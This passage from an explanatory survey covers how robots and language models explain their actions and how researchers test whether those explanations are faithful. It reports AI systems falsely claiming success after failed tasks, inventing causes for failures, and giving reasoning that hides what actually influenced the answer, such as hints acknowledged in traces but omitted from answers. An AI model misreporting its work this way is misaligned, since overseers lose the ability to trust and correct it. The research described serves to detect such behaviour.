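If the model writes the description first, the description becomes part of the input from which it computes the movement, and so can affect the movement. If the action comes first, the movement is already fixed when the model starts to write, so the description can report it but not change it.

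Wulff and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the model's movements with those in recorded demonstrations. It is 1 when two movements point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The number of steps in the table shows how finely the model divides the range of each movement.

| Version of the model | Action only | Action and description |
|---|---|---|
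| 10 steps | 0.006 | 0.145 |
| 25 steps | −0.011 | 0.097 |
| 50 steps | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 50 steps, after training on RoboVQA | 0.011 | 0.160 |

The researchers conclude that a model acts better when it also has to describe its actions. Three of the four rows support this, but two further comparisons in the paper show no gain. Even the best score, 0.160, means that the model's movements barely matched the direction of the demonstrated ones. Putting the action first raised the similarity from 0.011 to 0.038, but both values are too close to zero to favor either order. With scores this low, the experiment is weak evidence about how a competent robot would behave.

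Using one model for both outputs doesn't guarantee that they agree, as Wulff and colleagues acknowledge. The model could write "push the blue mug to the left" and output tokens that move the arm to the right. It also learned to write descriptions from captions of recorded episodes, so it learned what people write about such a push, which need not include why the model chose it. Wulff and colleagues aim to make clear what the robot is doing and how, and leave people to infer the reason.

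### An outside model that imitates the policy

An explanation can also come from a program with no access to the inside of the robot. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use only records of the situations a robot was in and what it did. Their method has three steps:

1. Software trains a decision tree to imitate the policy. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The software also collects examples from situations that the tree itself gets into, so that small errors don't build up.
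2. To explain one action, the software follows the tree from the first question to that action and keeps the answers along the way.
3. A language model receives these answers as text, with a description of the task and some examples, and writes the explanation.

The researchers tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer might clear rubble as soon as it finds any, or it might explore every room first. Sometimes both strategies lead to the same next move, such as going east, so an observer who sees only that move can't tell which strategy the engineer is following.

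For an agent that explored first, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90 percent of these ambiguous cases when it received the path through the tree. It got none right when it received a list of past situations and actions, or no information about past behavior. For an agent that cleared rubble first, it scored 90 percent with the path, 60 percent with the list and 70 percent with neither. GPT-4 evidently defaulted to the rubble-first strategy for any agent in a rescue task, and only the path overrode that default. Each figure comes from 20 cases. Even with the path, GPT-4 identified the exploring agent's specific goal in only 35 percent of the ambiguous cases.

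The same thing could happen in the kitchen. A language model given only the fact that the robot took the nearer of two mugs will probably give nearness as the reason, since most people would. A tree trained on many errands might show that the robot reached for blue mugs wherever they stood. Color is the true cause in the mug example, and the robot's planner would have no record of it.

But the records have to include cases where the possible explanations predict different actions. If the blue mug was always the nearest one, a tree that splits on color and a tree that splits on distance predict the same actions, and somebody would have to put the red mug nearest to find out which tree is right. Even when the tree and the policy always agree, they are different mechanisms, and Zhang and colleagues state that their explanations may not represent the actual decision process. Like Jacovi and Goldberg,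 they ask only that an explanation be faithful enough to be useful. In their study with 29 people, the explanations helped participants predict an agent's next move about as well as explanations by a human expert did.

The accuracy tests were also easier than a kitchen would be. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the true reasons to compare with. But such rules are probably easier for a tree to imitate than a neural network that controls an arm. The tree also needs a list of facts, such as whether a room contains rubble, and can't work directly from camera images.

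### Messages that steer the agent

In all of these designs, the explanation may have no influence on the action. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz tried to prevent this through training. Their simulated agent learns by trial and error. It moves through five rooms, four of which contain identical ducks with nonsense names such as "dax" and "kleeg". It has to touch the duck with a given name, but it can read a duck's name only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The names usually stay in place from one trial to the next but occasionally change places, so the agent does best if it remembers which name is where.

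The simplest way to make such an agent report its beliefs is to add a decoder, a network that translates the agent's memory into a readable message such as "The dax is in the red room." The message can match what the agent does next, which Roy and colleagues call correlational faithfulness. But a decoder reports information in the memory whether or not the agent uses it. Causal faithfulness is stricter and requires that if someone replaces the message with one that names another room, the agent goes to that room.

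A decoder can't meet this standard because its message goes nowhere. An obvious fix is to feed the message back to the agent as input. In simplified notation, the agent then updates its memory m at each moment by

m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(t))

where x is what the agent observes, z is its own message and f is a learned function. In the experiments this barely helped. The memory already contains everything in the message, so the agent has no reason to use the message as well.

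Causal Self-Talk gives it a reason. During training, the researchers sometimes replace the current memory with the one from the start of the episode, m(0):

m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), z(t), m(0))

After the swap, the message is the agent's only source for what it has learned about the ducks. In the most successful version, the swap happened at random in about 3 percent of steps, and the agent had to continue and earn rewards using the information in the message, so it learned to write useful messages and to act on them. Two other versions simulated the swap on recorded episodes and trained the agent to recover either its memory or its behavior from the message.

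To test the result, Roy and colleagues inserted a message saying that the requested duck was in a randomly chosen room. Agents from all three versions went to that room far more often than agents with a decoder, even one that fed its messages back. When no message was inserted, their reports were about as accurate as the decoder's. Results were weaker when the message was a sentence about one duck instead of a table of all four, and the version that rebuilt the memory made little progress with sentences. True messages also helped the agents find the right duck, so the same channel can be used to give instructions.

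The inserted messages worked only after the researchers had also reset the agent's memory to its starting state. A message therefore has to contain everything the agent needs, which is possible with four ducks but unrealistic in a house. Training also required the true location of every duck as a model for the messages, and a home robot would not have that information. The messages state where the agent believes things are but leave out its goals and preferences. A robot built this way might truthfully report that it went to the kitchen because it believed the mugs were there, and an owner could test that by changing the message. The robot would need another kind of message, and training data for it, to explain why it preferred a blue mug.

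## How does a robot explain a task that went wrong?

Suppose the robot drops the blue mug on its way to the living room, and the owner asks what happened. This is often easier to answer than why the robot chose that mug, because much of the cause of a fall lies outside the neural network that made the choice, and leaves evidence. Video may show an empty gripper, a microphone may record a crash, and force sensors may register a sudden loss of weight. A model that had no part in the robot's decisions can use this evidence to work out what went wrong, and people can check its account.

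Explanations of failures can also include claims that are much harder to check. Sensor data can confirm or refute a robot's claim that "the mug slipped", but "I gripped it lightly because I took it for a paper cup" is a claim about the robot's policy. A force log may show that the grip was light, but it doesn't show whether the robot mistook the mug for a paper cup.

### From a recording to an explanation

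Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, introduced a method that several later studies build on. Software first condenses the recording of a failed task into text, in three layers:

1. The bottom layer covers every frame. Vision software builds a scene graph of the relevant objects, and an audio model gives each sound the best-fitting label from a fixed list.
2. The middle layer keeps only the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or ends, or the robot finishes a subgoal. Each entry gives the time, the robot's action and what the sensors recorded.
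3. The top layer keeps only the end of each subgoal, such as "put pot in sink".

GPT-4 first uses the top layer to check whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If a subgoal failed, GPT-4 receives the middle layer up to that point and explains the failure. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. It then uses its explanation to write a corrected plan.

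In one simulated test, the robot had to boil water. After 44 seconds it tried to put the pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. The middle layer had an entry from eight seconds earlier, when the robot was on its way to the stove. The image showed an empty gripper and the pot on a countertop, so the robot could have put the pot down, but the sound label was "something drops". GPT-4 concluded that the robot had dropped the pot at that moment.

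The test set, RoboFail, has 100 simulated failures and 30 failures of a real robot arm that a person steered in a toy kitchen. Human raters compared each explanation with the known cause.

| Failures | Correct explanation | Correct time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, in carrying out the plan | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| Simulated, in the plan itself | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Real, in carrying out the plan | 68.8% | 93.8% |
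| The same, without sound | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Real, in the plan itself | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The real-world results are a better guide than the simulated ones, because the simulator gave the software the correct objects and their states. But the real-world results are based on few cases. The percentages imply 16 real-world failures in carrying out the plan, so sound led to a net gain of three correct explanations. Sound made no difference for faulty plans.

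Another result suggests that the explanations were useful. In simulation, GPT-4's corrected plans fixed 79.1 percent of execution failures when it had an explanation, and 41.9 percent when it did not. In one case, a cup was blocking the coffee machine. The new plan moved the cup first when GPT-4 had the explanation, but without it the robot repeated the plan that had just failed.

The method assumes that only the robot's actions change anything, so it could go wrong if a guest had taken the pot. It also needs a microphone, which the robot in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) lacked. Liu and colleagues add that the method is less effective for failures in controlling the arm. For example, the explanation of the dropped pot gives no reason for the fall.

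### Noticing that something went wrong

A robot can only explain a failure that it or its owner has noticed. Language models that control robots sometimes report success after a task has failed, according to *From Language to Action* (2026).

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to catch such failures. Robot datasets contain few failures, so the researchers created more by altering successful runs. In a simulator, they changed the robot's movements, for example so that the gripper did not close. For recordings of real robots, they changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the images, or replaced the final image with the first one so that the robot seemed to have done nothing. They also put errors into plans. This gave them about 36,000 examples, balanced between successes and failures.

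The model, also called Guardian, compares images from before and after each step, writes a reasoning trace and then gives a verdict. On new examples made in the same way, it was right 85 percent of the time for simulated robots and 88 percent for real ones. Before the training, the underlying model had scored 65 and 69 percent. The researchers also used three tests with real robots that were not part of the training:

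| Test | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, steps | 86% | 80% |
| RoboFail, plans | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail, steps | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA, steps | 85% | 79% |

The steps in UR5-Fail are probably the closest to what a home robot would face, because a robot policy made the mistakes on its own. Guardian did no better on them than GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. Across the tests that sort failures by type, Guardian recognized 91 percent of successful steps but 76 percent of failed ones. It caught 96 percent of the failures in which nothing had changed, but 61 percent of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. It would therefore be more likely to miss a mug on the wrong shelf than one that the robot never picked up.

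Even so, Guardian helped a real robot arm recover from failures. The arm completed 82 of 120 trials when Guardian checked each step and allowed up to three retries, compared with 43 without a checker. In half of the trials, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working.

All these figures measure verdicts rather than explanations. Pacaud and colleagues did examine 300 reasoning traces and found that the verdict always matched the analysis before it. This match, which they call faithfulness, shows only that the text is consistent with itself. When the verdict was wrong, the first error was usually a false description of the images, so an owner could read a consistent account of something that had not happened.

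Newer general models detect most failures but are worse at explaining them. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on recordings averaging 12 seconds. The model distinguished success from failure 95.8 percent of the time, but chose the right type of failure 49.5 percent of the time and found its start to within half a second only 27.8 percent of the time. The start is easy to miss on video. In one recording, the gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the resulting spill was not visible until 16.4 seconds.

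ProTracer gives the same model a written account of how the gripper and arm moved. Fixed rules produce this account, so no language model can add invented details. With it, the model identified the right type of failure 72.9 percent of the time and the right start 71.2 percent of the time. Its score for the start fell to 30.8 percent without the movement data, and its score for the type fell to 15.0 percent without the images. The gripper data mainly helped the model tell when something went wrong, while the images helped it tell what had happened. On recordings that averaged 54 seconds, ProTracer got the type right 57.9 percent of the time.

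### Why did it slip?

Cheap sensors can check a robot's claim that "the mug slipped." The detector in *SAFE* (2026) combines an acoustic sensor with readings from the gripper's motor, and it recognized slipping in 131 of the 144 short segments where it occurred.

Sensor data can sometimes also show why the object slipped. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated an arm that lost its grip because it squeezed too weakly, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. A simple classifier identified the cause from force and gripper data 98.6 percent of the time. The best image classifier was right 54.5 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for guessing. The researchers had chosen causes that a camera can't show directly, so the image classifiers were bound to do worse, but how much worse was not known in advance.

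The researchers then asked six open VLMs for the cause. With images alone, none did better than always naming the most common cause. With the force data added as ten lines of text, four did. How often the models answered that the cause "cannot be determined" depended heavily on the layout of the question. The researchers tested this on six combinations of model and failure type. In three of them, moving that option from last to first reduced its use from 78–100 percent to 0–6 percent.

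A robot with such an unreliable diagnosis may do better to ask the owner. Pathak and Krishna assign a cost of 1 to the right repair, 11 to a wrong repair followed by the right one, and 3 to a question. They assume that the person names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15 percent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

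acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.59, so a robot that is right less often than that should ask. The models did not follow this rule. How often they asked did not depend on the penalty for asking, even when the researchers quadrupled it.

### Explaining a failure from logs

Robots also record what their software does. According to *ROS Help Desk* (2025), an estimated 55 percent of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained software from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free framework that produces log messages in a standard format. A language model can turn these messages into an answer for someone who can't read them.

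The comparison by Love and colleagues, whose home robot has a separate explainer for each module, also shows how often such answers are wrong. The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refuses to help, so they knew the true cause in each case.

| Method | Names the true cause | Includes a false statement | Names the cause without false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
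| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| All the explainers answer, and a model combines them | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| Only the relevant explainer answers | 97% | 7% | 93% |

In one situation, the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger. The combined version gave this reason but wrongly added that the robot's plan had been faulty. An owner who believed this might try to fix a sound plan. All three methods used a 14-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer, so a stronger model might make fewer errors. The test also did not include a VLA, whose logs would be less informative.

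Specialized training, or fine-tuning, does not reliably stop models from inventing causes for failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models did so in unfamiliar surroundings. Another safeguard is to check whether the model has looked at the evidence. In *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025), a language model calls software tools to find out why a robot can't carry out an instruction. If the model gives a final answer before all its calls have returned, a supervising program warns it that it may have made up the results.

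### When the words and the picture disagree

A robot can also show its owner a picture of the failure alongside a written or spoken explanation. Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures*, studied whether written explanations agree with such pictures. Their pictures show the robot's camera view, its plan up to the failure and the part of its scene graph that concerns the current action.

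In one example, a robot failed to turn on a television. According to the text explanation from the REFLECT method, it failed because it could not find the remote control, but the picture showed that it had detected the remote on the table, under a book. The text explanation contradicted the robot's plan or scene graph in 29 of 260 examples based on RoboFail, or about 11 percent. Human experts wrote some of the explanations, so this is not the error rate of the language model alone.

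The researchers trained a classifier to detect when the picture contradicts the text and when it only fails to support it. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.87 out of 1, but only 0.59 on kinds of task not in its training data. When the picture contradicts the text, the system treats the text as wrong and replaces it with a sentence that names only the task, the action that failed and the time. This removes the contradiction, but the owner no longer learns the cause. When the picture only fails to support the text, the system searches for a better picture from another moment.

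Even when a robot's text and picture explanations agree, both could be wrong if they are based on the same faulty scene graph.

### What the records cannot settle

Some causes of failure leave no evidence, even when they are outside the robot. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand while pushing a door with the other. The door opens only if the push is strong enough while the key is turned, and the required force varies between attempts. If the key hand is late, the push ends before the key is turned. The sensors then show how hard the robot pushed, but not whether that force would have opened the door.

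The robot can still act sensibly without knowing what caused a failure. It fixed 297 of 386 failures within two tries by correcting the most likely problem first and then, if that failed, correcting both the timing and the force. A robot that was told the true causes fixed the same number, while one that always settled on a single cause fixed 211. An honest explanation to the owner would be "My hand was late, and I may also have pushed too weakly."

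The same study shows that a model's answers may leave out information present in its internal activity. Bonin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL 8B as it processed images of the failures. The classifier scored about 0.98 at recognizing a late hand, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own yes-or-no answers scored from 0.37 to 0.98, depending on the question's wording.

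This matters for the claim "I gripped it lightly because I took it for a paper cup", which combines several claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The mug slipped | Video, sound or motor readings |
| The grip was light | A log of the gripper's force |
| The robot took the mug for a paper cup | A log of object labels, if the robot uses them |
| That is why it gripped lightly | Repeating the grasp with only the label or the mug's appearance changed |

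A robot with separate modules might have a log showing that the vision software output "paper cup" and the grasping software then looked up a low force for paper cups. If the grasping software always works this way, the log supports the whole explanation. A VLA may never produce such a label. It might have gripped lightly because most of its training demonstrations used light grips, in which case it would have held a steel mug just as lightly. The force log and the video of the fall would look the same whether or not the VLA had mistaken the object for a paper cup, so a language model with only those records could write the paper-cup explanation in both cases.

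## What makes an explanation faithful, and how can this be tested?

Suppose we ask whether a robot gripped a mug lightly because it mistook it for a paper cup. The answer depends on what caused the grip inside the robot. To answer such questions, researchers need a testable definition of faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues give a strong definition, which requires experiments on the robot, and a weaker one, which requires only a record of what the robot saw, wrote and did.

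They also distinguish faithfulness from usefulness. They call a reasoning trace functional if it improves the robot's performance, but a functional trace can still give the wrong reason for the robot's action.

### Rewriting one step

The strong definition treats a trace as a series of steps. Foutter and colleagues study driving traces with three steps: a description of the scene, a reason and a decision. In the mug example, these might be "A blue mug stands in front of a red one", "The blue mug is easier to reach" and "Take the blue mug".

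The trace is faithful in the strong sense if it mediates the action, meaning that the camera image influences the movement only through these steps. If someone rewrites a step, the movement should then change accordingly. For a trace of three steps, the condition is

p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z₃)]

- o is the observation, such as the camera image.
- z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the description, the reason and the decision.
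- a is the movement.
- k is the number of the step that the researcher rewrites. The steps before it, z₁ to zₖ₋₁, stay as they were.
- do(zₖ = z′) means that the researcher replaces step k with the new text z′, whatever the policy wrote there.
- p(a | …) is the probability of the movement a under the conditions after the bar.
- E[…] is an average over the steps that the policy writes after the new one. If the researcher rewrites the decision itself, no steps follow, and the right side is the probability of the movement given the new decision.

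Suppose a researcher changes the reason to "The owner wants the red mug" and the policy rewrites the decision. It writes "Take the red mug" 90 percent of the time and names the blue mug otherwise. The arm picks up the red mug in 95 percent of trials when the decision names it, and in 5 percent when the decision names the blue one. A faithful policy should then take the red mug 86 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). If the robot takes the blue mug as often as before, something other than the trace is determining its choice.

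The "do" distinguishes an experiment from an observation. A robot may write "Take the red mug" mostly when the red mug is nearer. If it then takes the red mug, the text may have caused the movement, or the mug's position may have caused both. Inserting the text when the blue mug is nearer shows which is true.

The right side of the formula does not contain o, so the image may affect the movement only through the decision the policy has written. A robot arm could hardly meet this condition literally, because "Take the red mug" doesn't give the mug's position and the arm needs the camera to reach it. The condition is more realistic for the choice of mug than for the exact path of the hand.

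### Checking a trace for consistency

Foutter and colleagues consider such experiments generally impractical as a training goal. They therefore propose a weaker measure, trace consistency, which checks whether five pairs of items agree:

| Pair | Question for the mug |
|---|---|
| Scene and description | Does the image show a blue mug in front of a red one? |
| Description and reason | Does the description support the claim that the blue mug is easier to reach? |
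| Reason and decision | Is that a reason to take the blue mug? |
| Decision and movement | Does the hand go to the blue mug? |
| Reason and movement | Does the hand go to the mug that is easier to reach? |

Each check R gives 1 if the pair agrees and 0 if it does not. For a record τ of one run, the trace consistency is the product

F(τ) = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

One failed check makes the whole product zero.

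Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness in the strong sense. If each step alone determines the next, the content of every later step must come from the earlier ones, and a perfect judge would find all five pairs consistent.

This argument assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before. The robot that mistook a red bowl for the red mug gave its real reason, but its trace would fail the first check because the image shows a bowl. A policy that always went left after writing "right" would fail the fourth check, even though its text completely controlled its movements. A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong, but the robot may still have acted for the reason it stated.

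### Two policies with the same trace

Consistency is not enough, because a policy can write a sensible trace and then choose its movement without using it. Suppose two policies both describe the mugs correctly, give nearness as the reason and name the nearer mug in their decision. One then takes whichever mug is named in its decision, while the other ignores the text and takes whichever mug looks nearer in the image.

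| Situation | Policy that follows its trace | Policy that ignores its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mug nearer | Writes "Take the blue mug" and takes it | Writes "Take the blue mug" and takes it |
| Red mug nearer | Writes "Take the red mug" and takes it | Writes "Take the red mug" and takes it |
| Trace consistency in both situations | 1 | 1 |
| Blue mug nearer, but a researcher changes the decision to "Take the red mug" | Takes the red mug | Takes the blue mug |

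The two policies write the same words and make the same choice for every arrangement of the mugs, so we could not tell them apart by recording a thousand errands or by moving the mugs. Only changing the text while leaving the scene alone reveals the difference. In the formula, the probability of taking the red mug after this edit should be 1. It is 1 for the policy that follows its trace and 0 for the one that ignores it.

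The policy that ignores its trace does choose by nearness, so its stated reason is accurate. But further training could change how it chooses without changing the explanation it gives the owner.

Real training can produce something similar. *ARC* (2026), a paper on reasoning in robot models, examined how much the part of a model that generates movements attended to the image and to the text. After two existing kinds of training with written reasoning, it attended strongly to the image and little to the text. A model can learn to write the expected sentences while still generating its movements from the image. Training on traces that connect the current situation, the intended effect and the next action substantially increased attention to the text. Attention only shows where the model could be getting information, so a researcher would still have to change the text to test whether the movement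 depends on it.

### Tests from research on language models

Researchers first developed most of these tests for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added hints to the questions. Some prompts included worked examples whose correct answer was always "(A)", and in others the user suggested an answer. They counted the model's reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed its answer but the reasoning did not mention the hint.

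In one case, Claude 1.0 had to say whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a hint, it correctly explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the hint was a set of examples all answered "(A)", which here meant "implausible", it wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf. Hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent across 13 kinds of task. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported a hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

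In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning instead of the question. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of questions.

| Change to the trace | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting it off after each sentence | Whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning | The full trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent on three sets of science questions |
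| Adding a mistake and letting the model continue | Whether the answer depends on what the trace says | Broadly the same pattern |
| Replacing it with dots | Whether the extra computation alone improves the answers | No gain in accuracy |
| Rewording it | Whether the exact wording contains hidden information | Similar accuracy |

In one algebra problem, the model had to take 24 percent of 30 percent and correctly answered 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The trace evidently affected this answer.

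Lanham and colleagues also found little relation between how much a trace influenced the answer and how much it improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than in any other question set except algebra. A robot's improvement with reasoning turned on is therefore a poor measure of how closely it follows its written reasoning.

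If a model's answer stays the same after its trace is edited, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning without needing to write it down. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a trace is faithful.

### Why hint tests stopped working

A hint test can score only the cases in which the hint changes the answer. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the company's best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehavior that its recent models no longer regularly showed, so the results had stopped being meaningful, and that the company had no good replacement.

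Reasoning traces sometimes reveal influences that final answers omit. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In 11.8 percent, it did not acknowledge the hint in either place. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0 percent of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. If a robot's model behaves the same way, its saved trace could reveal an influence that its spoken explanation leaves out.

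Hint tests may also be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, since every short explanation leaves something out. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. An owner who asks a robot a question usually hears one answer, so they would often miss a reason that appears in only one of 16 attempts.

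The tests also disagree. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed another test. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, point out that different tests have given the same models scores from 0 to 100 percent on the same data. They say these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs without examining how it produced them. A claim that a robot's explanations are "80 percent faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

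### Removing the cited cause from the image

If a robot says that it took the blue mug because it was nearest, a researcher can move the mug and ask again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this kind of test for questions about images:

1. A VLM answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
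2. A language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. For each feature, image-editing software makes a new image in which only that feature is different.
4. The VLM answers the same question about the new image and explains its answer again. A language model then judges both.

The judge gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and another if the new explanation reflects it. A feature's score is the product of the two, so the model must pass both checks to earn the point for that feature. The overall score is the average over the features. If an explanation cites two features and the model passes both checks for one but only one check for the other, it scores (1 × 1 + 0 × 1)/2, or 0.5.

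Five models from 2024 and 2025 were tested on 120 pairs of images and questions. Their scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores depend heavily on which model chooses the features and judges the answers. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in this role, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop about as large as the gap between the best and second-best models.

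Changing one feature may also fail to reveal its influence if another feature supports the same answer. Suppose a model's answer is that a man is a doctor, and its explanation is that he has a white coat and a stethoscope. Replacing the stethoscope with headphones may not change the answer, because the coat is still there, even if the stethoscope contributed to the original answer. The edits also have to be precise. Ding and colleagues instructed the language model to change only one thing, but one of their examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and also replaces the hose with a cello.

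Parcalabescu and Frank compare what influenced a model's answer with what influenced its explanation, without editing the scene. They estimate how much each word and image patch contributed to each, then measure how similar the two patterns are. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. In four open VLMs with 7 billion parameters each, the image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. A robot with such a model might cite details of the kitchen that had little influence on its choice. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) reports that this kind of agreement between decisions and explanations is largely unrelated to accuracy, so a robot that makes better decisions will not necessarily explain them better.

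### Predicting the next choice

An explanation should also help people predict what the robot will do next. An owner who hears "It was the nearest mug" will expect the robot to take the red mug when that one is nearer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

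Observers see a model's decision in one case and predict its decision in a similar one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The gain is the share of their errors that the explanation removes. If they are right 70 percent of the time without it and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. A negative gain means that the explanation misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases described a person, and the model had to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The second case in each pair came from the same dataset and usually differed in one or two details. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, acted as the observers.

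Explanations improved observers' predictions for every model, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. But in about 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

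Observers may also rely on their own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out. Measuring accuracy without the explanation partly controls for this. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had made the same decision. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. The other four model families showed smaller differences. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the replacements were about nine-tenths as useful, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

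In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne and colleagues note that they measure whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, not whether the text helped cause the decision. This is why their test could not tell apart the two policies that both take the nearest mug. It would catch a policy that writes about nearness but always takes the blue mug. If the blue mug is nearer at the start, the tests would turn out as follows:

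| Test | Follows its trace | Ignores its trace, takes the nearest mug | Ignores its trace, takes the blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the decision to "Take the red mug" | Takes red | Takes blue | Takes blue |
| Deleting the trace | Has no basis for choosing | Takes blue | Takes blue |
| Moving the red mug to the front | Takes red | Takes red | Takes blue |
| Predicting new choices from "It was the nearest mug" | Correct | Correct | Wrong whenever the red mug is nearer |

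An owner who only wants to know which mug the robot will bring tomorrow can rely on the last two tests, but someone who wants to correct the robot by editing its trace needs the first.

### When the answer is a movement

These tests are harder to apply to a robot's movements than to multiple-choice answers. An answer either changes or stays the same, but a movement consists of numbers that may change slightly every time. Researchers therefore have to know how much the movement varies when the meaning of the trace stays the same.

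In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the behavior of a simulated arm by editing the traces its policy wrote. Before relying on these edits, they took a trace that the policy had just written and put it back unchanged. The first movement still shifted by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest component (0.092). An edit that shifted this movement by 0.02 would therefore be no evidence that the policy had used the new text. They made this check at only one moment, so the variation could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

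The direction of the change also matters. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) examines whether correcting a trace changes the action in the intended direction, and describes a case in which the correction barely changed the action. If a researcher rewrites "Take the blue mug" as "Take the red mug" and the hand moves faster toward the blue one, the edit has changed the action, but the robot has not followed the text.

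A robot also works in a closed loop, in which each movement changes what the camera sees next. The policy that Trinh and colleagues tested writes a new trace every 10 steps. If they had edited only the first trace, the policy could have returned to its original plan in the next one, so they replaced every trace. Even then, the camera image also influences later movements. Once the hand is close to the red mug, the image alone may be enough for the policy to continue toward it.

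Researchers can avoid this by running the policy on a recorded image and comparing the movements it proposes with and without the edit. This isolates the immediate effect of the text, but it can't show whether the robot would end up holding a different mug. Any test on recorded scenes has this limit. Foutter and colleagues tested their driving models on recorded scenes and note that this method misses errors that build up as a car drives.

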